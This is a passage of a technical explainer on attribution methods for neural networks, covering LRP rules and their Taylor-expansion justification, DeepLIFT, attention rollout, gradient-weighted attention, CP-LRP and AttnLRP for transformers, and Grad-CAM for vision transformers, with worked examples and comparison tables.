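Early work applied one rule to the whole network. The basic rule then produces the same noise as gradient times input, because the gradients of deep ReLU networks can vary erratically between similar inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. The alpha-beta rule gives cleaner heatmaps, but they barely depend on the class. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) applied each rule throughout VGG-16 to explain its output for a photograph of a dog and a cat. With either rule, the heatmaps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlighted the same areas.

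With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, each step only mixes positive shares of relevance, so the differences between classes shrink from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and another with all of it on the right. Three layers down, the left unit has 50.4% of the relevance for the first class and 49.6% for the second. Sixt and colleagues showed that in deep networks this mixing can make the heatmap almost independent of the upper layers, so it can stay the same even when the last layer's weights are randomised.

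The usual solution is to combine rules. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the following:

| Layer | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | Epsilon, or basic for the very top | Keeps the evidence for and against the chosen class |
| Convolutional layers | Gamma, or alpha-beta | Limits the noise that builds up over many layers |
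| Max pooling | All relevance goes to the largest input | Only that input affected the result |
| Average pooling | Any rule for linear layers | Averaging is a linear layer with equal weights |
| First layer, with pixels as input | The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule | Takes the permitted range of pixel values into account |

(Sarpong and Commey instead assign the gamma rule to the upper layers.)

The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule measures each pixel's contribution relative to the value that would lower the unit's total most, which is the lowest permitted value if the pixel's weight is positive and the highest if it is negative. A black pixel with a value of 0 and a weight of −2 contributes nothing under the basic rule. If white is 1, the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule gives it a contribution of 2, because a white pixel would have lowered the unit's total by 2. At least in the first layer, this avoids the problem with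 gradient times input, which gives every pixel with a value of 0 a score of zero.

The flat rule, an alternative for the lowest layers, divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. This makes the heatmap coarser. If every convolutional and pooling layer uses the rule, the heatmap looks much like a class activation map.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested combined rules by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box drawn around an object. They used VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs and a smaller network on Pascal VOC. Combined rules located objects better than uniform rules and distinguished better between classes. The test assumes that the networks relied mainly on the objects. To check this, the researchers covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more. This supports the assumption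 on average, but a correct heatmap for a single photograph might still highlight the background.

Combining rules doesn't fully solve the problem of class sensitivity. If the convolutional layers use alpha-beta with $\beta=0$, the upper layers can change the strength of each region of the heatmap but have little effect on the detail within it. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the example of a network whose last feature maps are 8 by 8, where the choice of class can only rescale the heatmap on an 8-by-8 grid.

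The same rule can also assign relevance to a feature that has no effect. Suppose one unit computes $x_1+x_2$, another computes $x_2$, and the output subtracts the second from the first. For positive inputs, the output is $x_1$. At (1, 1), the basic rule correctly gives $x_1$ all the relevance. Alpha-beta with $\beta=0$ assigns all the relevance to the first unit and then splits it equally between the two inputs, so $x_2$ receives ½.

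### The Taylor-expansion justification and its weak points

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues derived several of them from Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slope at a nearby point. Their procedure, deep Taylor decomposition, applies the expansion to one unit at a time.

For each unit, the procedure chooses a root point $\tilde x$, a set of inputs at which the unit's relevance would be zero. The relevance then equals the slope multiplied by the distance from the root point, added up over the inputs:

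$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=c_j\,w_{ij}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

The factor $c_j$ is the unit's relevance divided by its activation, which the method treats as a constant. A ReLU is a straight line when active, so the expansion is exact for a single unit. In the example with weights 3 and −2, $c_j$ is 1 and a root point is any pair of inputs for which $3\tilde x_1=2\tilde x_2$. Different choices give different rules:

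| Rule | Root point | Distance from the input (2, 1) | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 6, −2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.65 | 4.8, −0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | (0.67, 1) | 1.33 | 4, 0 |
| $w^2$ | (1.08, 1.62) | 1.11 | 2.77, 1.23 |

The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root point and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It suits inputs that can take any value. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta=0$ reaches its root point by reducing only the inputs with positive weights, never below zero, so that point is a possible output of a ReLU layer. Samek and colleagues attribute the basic rule's noise to its root point being far from the input, which brings irrelevant differences into the comparison.

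The epsilon rule stops partway to zero. In the example with a weight of −5.9, it stops halfway, at (1, 0.5), where the unit's relevance is still 2. The rule never distributes this missing half.

Montavon and colleagues tested the approach on a network with one hidden layer that detected whether an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Squared gradients placed considerable relevance on the empty border. Expanding the whole network at once, around the nearest root point, lost a large part of the relevance. The $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules conserved all the relevance and put most of it on the target digit.

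The rules are harder to justify this way for a deep network, because $c_j$ depends on the same activations that the expansion varies. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums weaken this dependence enough to ignore it. That is plausible, but they give no bound on the resulting error.

Sixt and Landgraf identify more serious problems. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. The LRP rules include no check for this. In a small three-layer network with random weights, every rule they tested produced some root points outside the region. They did not train the network, since one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid root points.

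The theory also allows too many explanations. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. That is close to gradient times input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their rate of change enters the calculation in the next layer down. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any heatmap.

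Deep Taylor decomposition therefore explains how a rule divides relevance at one unit, but it does not prove that the final heatmap is correct. Only tests on the network in question can justify a particular combination of rules.

### DeepLIFT and its reference activations

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between the score at the input and the score at a reference input, just as Integrated Gradients does with its baseline. It runs the network on both and records every activation. On the way back, each ReLU uses the ratio of its total change in output to its total change in input, in place of its slope:

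$$m=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z')}{z-z'}$$

Here $z$ is the ReLU's input for the example and $z'$ is its input for the reference. Linear layers use their ordinary weights, and their biases cancel because they are the same in both runs. DeepLIFT multiplies these factors along each route from a feature to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change from its reference value. The attributions add up to the difference between the example's score and the reference's score.

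The network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ shows the benefit. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so $m$ is ½. The two minus signs cancel, so $x$ receives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the network's output. DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needs many steps to get close.

The basic LRP rule does not avoid the saturation problem in this example, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit both LRP and DeepLIFT with avoiding it. At $x=2$ the ReLU outputs zero, so all the relevance goes to the output's bias of 1 and none to $x$. DeepLIFT succeeds because it uses a reference for comparison, but the difficulties of choosing a baseline therefore apply to it too.

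### Two equivalent networks with different attributions

Unlike Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT do not guarantee implementation invariance. At (3, 1), their attributions can differ between the two equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

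The networks subtract the same 1 from $x_1$, but $f$ does so in the second layer and $g$ in the first.

With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives the outer ReLU in $f$ a factor of ½, because its input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The inner ReLUs have factors of 1, so the attributions are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 × ½ = −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its factor is 1. The inner ReLU for $x_1$ has a factor of ⅔, because its input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The attributions are therefore 3 × ⅔ = 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

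LRP's results depend on how it treats the biases:

| Method | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic LRP, biases take no share | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic LRP, biases take a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Gamma rule with $\gamma=1$, biases take a share | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 |

When biases receive a share of the relevance, the basic rule equals gradient times input, which doesn't depend on how the network is implemented. The gamma rule still gives different results for equivalent networks, because it favours positive contributions separately at each layer. The choice is therefore between suppressing noise and treating equivalent networks alike. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proves that some rules for attention also violate implementation invariance.

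Supporters of LRP see its use of the architecture as an advantage. Montavon and colleagues argue that a deep network splits a complicated function into simpler ones, each easier to explain than the whole. Samek and colleagues accept LRP's dependence on the network's structure because it allows an explanation that takes about one backward pass and avoids gradient shattering. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance through the graph of operations that software already records for backpropagation, so that developers don't have to design a backward pass for each layer type.

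This defence is strongest for attributions to internal units, since $f$ and $g$ compute the same output by different steps. It is weaker for a heatmap over the input, because the difference between 1.5 and 2 does not help a reader who wants to know how the inputs affect the score.

### Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. In a trained network it uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, followed by a learned scale $s$ and shift $t$. Two linear steps in a row can always be written as one, so the preceding layer can absorb the normalisation:

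$$w'=\frac{s}{\sigma}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{s}{\sigma}\,(b-\mu)+t$$

Samek and colleagues describe this as the standard treatment. It takes place after training and before LRP, and leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Merging batch normalisation into the linear layer can change the attributions, however. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 3, weights 3 and −2, and no bias, so its contributions, 6 and −6, sum to zero. Batch normalisation with $\mu=-2$, $\sigma=2$, $s=1$ and $t=0$ turns that zero into 1. If LRP treats the two layers separately, the basic rule divides by zero at the linear layer. After merging, the weights are 1.5 and −1 and the bias is 1. If the unit's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 3 and −3, and the bias receives 1.

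Merging also removes one source of disagreement between equivalent networks, since a network with separate normalisation and its merged version now get the same heatmap. The attributions for $f$ and $g$ would still differ, because one subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. Merging also doesn't work for the normalisation layers in transformers, which compute new statistics for every input and so have no fixed values to merge.

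## How to attribute a transformer's output to its tokens

Relevance rules for convolutional networks assume that each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers also multiply activations by other activations, and they rescale each token's vector by a factor that depends on that vector. Because of these two operations, gradient-times-input attributions don't add up to the target score.

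### What breaks in a transformer

For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), gradient times input gives each factor the whole output of 6, so the total is 12. Attention contains two such products, queries times keys and attention weights times values. Many recent models also have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals that depend on the token. Ali and colleagues proved that an attention head conserves relevance only if a covariance term between the tokens' matching scores and embeddings is zero. This is unlikely because the network computes the scores from the embeddings.

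Softmax causes a different problem. If all $N$ matching scores are zero, it still gives each token a weight of $1/N$, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input, as with a bias.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1), as does any other two-entry vector whose second entry is larger. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient times input assigns zero relevance to both entries, even if the target score is the second output. Ali and colleagues showed that, in general, gradient times input preserves only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var})$ of the relevance, where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

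The same property can affect Integrated Gradients. If normalisation comes straight after the embeddings and the baseline is a zero vector, nearly every point on the line from the baseline to the input normalises to the same vector. The score then changes only very close to the baseline. Equally spaced steps can miss that change, and the completeness check detects the resulting error.

### Attention weights as an explanation

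Attention weights may not show which tokens led to a prediction, even though they are never negative, add up to one and set how much each token draws from the others. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested them on a range of language tasks and found that they often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Very different sets of weights could also produce equivalent predictions, which suggests that the learned weights were not the reason for the prediction.

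Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four checks:

- comparing learned weights with uniform ones
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs
- reusing frozen weights in a diagnostic model
- training a complete model to find alternative weights

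Alternative weights did exist, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic model. Learned weights therefore carry information that arbitrary substitutes lack.

The reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they measure each token's contribution to the output. A weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector is zero adds nothing to the output, and this cannot be seen from the weight alone. Bastings and Filippova's *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that faithful token importance calls for a method designed to produce it. Both sides of the dispute also worked mainly with recurrent networks, while a transformer has many attention layers whose effects build on one another.

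### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the weights of all layers. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into $\bar A^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

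Each row of $R$ belongs to one final token and gives its attributions to the input tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has two layers:

$$\hat A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token in the final layer gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725 from the first input token and 0.275 from the second. The 0.25 × 0.2 term is information that passed through the second token.

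Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from each input token. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) found that attention flow takes too much computation for large language models.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it fixes the residual signal at one half, whatever its actual size. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve. Rollout also ignores the target score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the result is the same whichever class is being explained, and that no token can count against a class.

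*AtMan* applied rollout to generated text by appending the target answer to the prompt and collecting the attention from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1. AtMan's own method, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect, reached 73.7.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout specific to a class in 2021. Their first version weighted attention by both gradients and relevance scores. The second, often called GAE, uses only gradients:

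$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\Big(\big(\nabla A_h^{(l)}\big)^{+}\odot A_h^{(l)}\Big),\qquad R=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

Here $\nabla A_h^{(l)}$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, the plus sign replaces negative entries with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight counts only if raising it would raise the score. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the method therefore cannot show evidence against the chosen output.

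In September 2026, Cui and Fan, in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), criticised the multiplication step. An attention weight times its gradient is a contribution to the score, so it has the score's units. If a model predicts a length in metres, multiplying two layers' contributions gives square metres. With $G_l$ for the weighted attention of layer $l$, two layers give

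$$(I+G_2)(I+G_1)=I+G_1+G_2+G_2G_1,$$

which adds metres to square metres.

The method still gives sensible heatmaps because the entries of $G$ are usually tiny. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Cui and Fan found an average entry of 0.00002 in a vision transformer, and only four of 2.3 billion entries reached 1. The products of such small entries are negligible, and simply adding up the layers gave nearly identical results in a test that removed image patches. But rollout uses the products to trace information through intermediate tokens. Without them, the method treats each position in a late layer as if it still held only its original token.

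The products can also dominate GAE's result. Cui and Fan built a linear three-layer model with fixed attention weights and multiplied its inputs by 10,000. Every token's true contribution grew by the same factor, so the ratio between the two tokens' attributions should have stayed the same, but it rose from about 1.06 to 1.79. Rescaling the target score can change the ratio in the same way, so users of GAE should compare its result with the plain sum over layers.

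Cui and Fan propose applying Integrated Gradients to the input of every attention layer and adding up the results for each position. This avoids the mismatched units, but a position's vector in a later layer already mixes several tokens. Cui and Fan's only evidence for the method is illustrative heatmaps and its completeness error.

### Two sets of relevance rules

CP-LRP, from Ali and colleagues, and AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, pass relevance through the whole transformer. Most of the steps are the same:

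1. Run the model and set the relevance of the chosen output equal to its target score.
2. At linear layers and residual additions, normally use the epsilon rule. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule for linear layers in vision transformers, which produce noisier attributions than language models.
3. At activation functions applied to single values, pass relevance through unchanged.
4. At normalisation layers, treat the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear.
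5. At attention layers, apply the CP-LRP or AttnLRP rule.

Let $A_{ji}$ be the attention weight from token $j$ to token $i$, $V_{ip}$ entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector, and $O_{jp}=\sum_iA_{ji}V_{ip}$ the output. **CP-LRP** holds the weights fixed and sends all relevance to the values:

$$R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

**AttnLRP** gives the values half of this amount and the attention weights the other half. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the matching scores $Z_{ji}$:

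$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

Finally, it divides the relevance of each matching score equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a token attends to two others with matching scores of 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and −4, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and its relevance is also 2. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and −1 to the two values. AttnLRP splits each of these amounts equally between the value and its weight, so the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The first matching score then receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82, and the second receives nothing because it is zero. The 0.82 is split equally between the query and the first token's key, which get 0.41 each. The softmax absorbs the remaining 0.18 of the weights' relevance, so it doesn't reach any token.

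Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is justified because softmax has a built-in bias, and they report that most rules that force exact conservation at the softmax are numerically unstable. They also argue that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation. For example, if a question word makes the model attend to a name, CP-LRP credits the name, whose content the attention head moved, while AttnLRP can also credit the question word through its query.

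Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP by starting from a blank text, restoring tokens from most to least relevant, and measuring the average probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random order scored 0.664, rollout 0.713, GAE 0.821, gradient times input 0.847 and CP-LRP 0.908. Most of the gain over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule, which scored 0.907 on its own. The attention rule alone scored 0.855.

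### Running the rules as gradient times input

Neither method needs a hand-written backward pass. Software can rewrite a few forward steps so that the outputs stay the same but some gradients disappear. In PyTorch, a function called *detach* keeps a number's value and blocks its gradient. Square brackets mark detached quantities here:

| Component | Rewritten forward step |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | $(x-\text{mean})/[\text{standard deviation}]$ |
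| Activation function $g$ | $x\cdot[g(x)/x]$ |
| Weights times values in CP-LRP | $[A]\,V$ |
| Weights times values in AttnLRP | $\tfrac12AV+[\tfrac12AV]$ |
| Queries times keys in AttnLRP | The same halving, applied to $QK^\top$ |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | No change |

An ordinary backward pass then gives a modified gradient, and each token's attribution is the dot product of its embedding with that gradient. In the normalisation example, the standard deviation is 1, so detaching it makes the second output $(x_2-x_1)/2$. Gradient times input now gives −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the score of 1.

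Arras and colleagues proved that these rewrites reproduce the relevance rules with the epsilon constant set to zero. At the time, LXT, the library from AttnLRP's developers, computed each layer's relevance explicitly. The rewritten AttnLRP ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach for models that forecast time series.

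### Three factors, two answers

AttnLRP's equal split makes attributions depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You, Zeng and colleagues, demonstrates this with $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, and the second gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

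| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out, feature set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

You et al. then trained attention networks without softmax on small images of handwritten digits. Such a network can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same weights and get the same output. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients matched exactly. The softmax between the two products in a standard transformer prevents this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in standard transformers.

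### Comparing the methods with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues also compared four methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using one version trained on SST and another trained on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. They calculated each token's leave-one-out score by masking only that token and recording the change in the predicted class's score before softmax. They computed the correlation between these scores and the attributions for each text, then averaged the correlations over the texts.

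Their second measure removed many tokens in sequence, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. If the attribution is good, the score stays high in the first case and drops quickly in the second, so a larger gap is better. For IMDB, they removed tokens in blocks of 16.

| Method | SST correlation | SST deletion gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
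| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. You et al. attribute the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current matching scores and so can miss the large effect of removing a token. They also suggest that the longer IMDB texts contain more correlated features.

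AttnLRP's deletion gap on SST was better by 0.04. Changing the attention rule in just one layer had a much larger effect. CP-LRP's rule gave a gap of 0.79 when used in all 12 layers, and 0.98 when AttnLRP's rule replaced it in layer 1.

The same experiment located the softmax error in the middle and later layers for SST, where using CP-LRP's rule only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55. The IMDB results fit this pattern less well, since changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while changing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

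Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On both datasets, its deletion gap was smaller than those of the two relevance methods. One likely reason is redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word may barely change the output, so both get low leave-one-out scores even though removing both would change it a lot.

A test with a different standard favours AttnLRP on some models. Arras and colleagues used about 28,000 sentences in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb, with a noun of the other number between subject and verb. They counted how often one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject:

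| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit, which ranked first on GPT-2, splits the score among the outputs of the model's blocks and traces only the attention part back to tokens. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. The test depends on the assumption that a model relied on the subject if it picked the right verb, which is plausible but not certain. Neither relevance method is a safe default for every transformer, so it makes sense to run both on the model being explained.

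### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier relevance methods attributed nothing to this information, and instead treats each input as a token paired with its position.

Some models add a position vector to the token's embedding, and the epsilon rule divides the relevance between the two. Llama models instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on position. In each layer separately, the method gives the rotation half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys. This step cannot build on CP-LRP, because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance.

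Bakish and colleagues used Llama 2 and IMDB reviews to repeat the test that restores tokens in order of relevance. Adding positional relevance raised AttnLRP's score from 0.779 to 0.796, and positional relevance alone scored 0.771. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3, the combined method scored 0.377, positional relevance alone 0.374 and AttnLRP 0.365. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia text, the gain was only 0.003. On vision transformers, the combined method did worse than AttnLRP in half of the tests that removed the most relevant patches first.

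Part of the gain comes from keeping only the positive relevance in each layer when adding it up. This hides evidence against the output and breaks conservation in the final scores. When Bakish and colleagues dropped this step on Llama 2, the score fell to 0.759, below that of plain AttnLRP.

### Testing attributions for generated text

Some tests for text generators keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution. Huang and Chan found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) that this rewards methods for giving every token a high attribution. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for preserving the model's prediction, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089.

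Their correction raises every attribution to the same power, which they choose so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

With this correction, Huang and Chan compared eight methods and a random control on two models and five datasets. They did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP. No method was clearly best at identifying tokens that preserve the prediction. In the example they plot, most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept at least half of the text, so their highest-ranked tokens alone were little better than randomly chosen ones.

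The paper's own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average when the test removed important tokens instead. On Llama, however, that lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, and raw attention has the better average on the other four.

### Choosing the target score for generated text

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has its own scores, so an explanation of "the answer" has to specify which of these scores it explains.

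1. Find the token that carries the decision. In "The capital is Paris", that is usually "Paris".
2. If there is a clear alternative, explain the difference between the two tokens' scores before softmax. Arras and colleagues do this for singular and plural verbs. A word that raises both scores by 5 gets credit for 5 if the target is a single score, but none if it is the difference, and only the difference affects which of the two the model prefers.
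3. For a longer answer, compute attributions for each generated token and keep them as a table, with one row per generated token. Huang and Chan explain the next token's score at every step and then aggregate.
4. To get one attribution per prompt token, add up the rows. With gradient times input or its modified versions, a single backward pass from the sum of the scores gives the same totals. To explain the probability of the whole answer, sum the tokens' log-probabilities instead.
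5. Report the relevance that falls on earlier generated tokens separately. Once the model has written "The capital is", those words are part of the input for "Paris" and can take relevance away from the prompt. Gradients cannot carry that share back to the prompt, because choosing each word was a discrete step.

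## How to adapt Grad-CAM to vision transformers

Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a convolutional layer, but a vision transformer has no such layer. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The tokens form a list without height or width, although their order records where each patch was. ViT-B/16 also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. This token collects information from the patches through attention, and the classifier uses only this token as its input.

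Each of the 768 entries can serve as a feature map if its values from all 196 patch tokens are arranged in a 14 × 14 grid, like those of VGG-16. Grad-CAM then needs a gradient for each grid, but the class token complicates this step.

### Why the last block gives a blank heatmap

Let $z_{\mathrm{cls}}$ be the class token and $z_i$ the token of patch $i$, both after the last block and the final normalisation. The target score is

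$$S_c=w_c\cdot z_{\mathrm{cls}}+b_c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i}=0.$$

The patch tokens do not appear in the formula, so changing them at this point cannot change the score. Every averaged gradient is therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank for every image.

The patches do affect the score one step earlier. Inside the last block, the attention layer updates the class token with a weighted sum of values computed from the patches. Suppose two patches have values 2 and 5 and attention weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the score equals the weighted sum, 3.2. The gradients of the score with respect to the two values are then 0.6 and 0.4. The attention layer also updates the patch tokens, but the rest of the block processes each token separately and the classifier uses only the class token. The patch gradients are therefore zero from the end of the attention step onwards.

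The last usable patch tokens are therefore those that enter the last attention layer. MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the documentation of an image-classification toolkit, warns against using the last block's output and recommends the normalisation layer before the last attention step. pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, the tutorial for a widely used Grad-CAM library, recommends the last layer before the pooling or classifier. That rule would give a blank map here, but the tutorial's code for ViT uses the output of the second-to-last block.

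### The procedure and its choices

1. Find out what the classifier reads. If it reads a class token, choose an activation before the last attention step. If it reads the average of the patch tokens, the final tokens will do.
2. Choose the target score and backpropagate it to that activation, as for a convolutional network.
3. Compute one weight for each of the 768 entries, usually by averaging its gradient over the patches.
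4. Remove the class token. Multiply each entry of the remaining tokens by its weight and add up the results, which leaves one number per patch.
5. Apply the ReLU, fill a 14-by-14 grid row by row and enlarge it to the size of the image. Counting from zero, patch 30 goes in row 2, column 2.

The class token normally comes first in the list. Removing the last token by mistake also leaves 196 numbers, so the software reports no error, but every remaining patch moves one cell along and the class token fills the top-left cell.

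**Which activation to read.** Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates within each block:

| Activation | Patch gradients in the last block of a class-token model |
|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | Non-zero |
| Attention weights | Non-zero only for the class token's own weights |
| Output of each attention head | Zero |
| Normalised tokens before the feed-forward layer | Zero |
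| Output of the feed-forward layer | Zero |
| Output of the whole block | Zero |

Wall and colleagues describe the tokens before attention as free of information from other patches. This is true only in the first block, because attention has already mixed information between patches by the time tokens reach later blocks.

Instead of averaging the gradient over patches, Grad-CAM can use the class token's gradient as the weights. This works even at the end of the model, where that gradient is $w_c$. The value for patch $i$ is then $w_c\cdot z_i$, which needs no backpropagation. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) computes the same quantity under the name Token-CAM.

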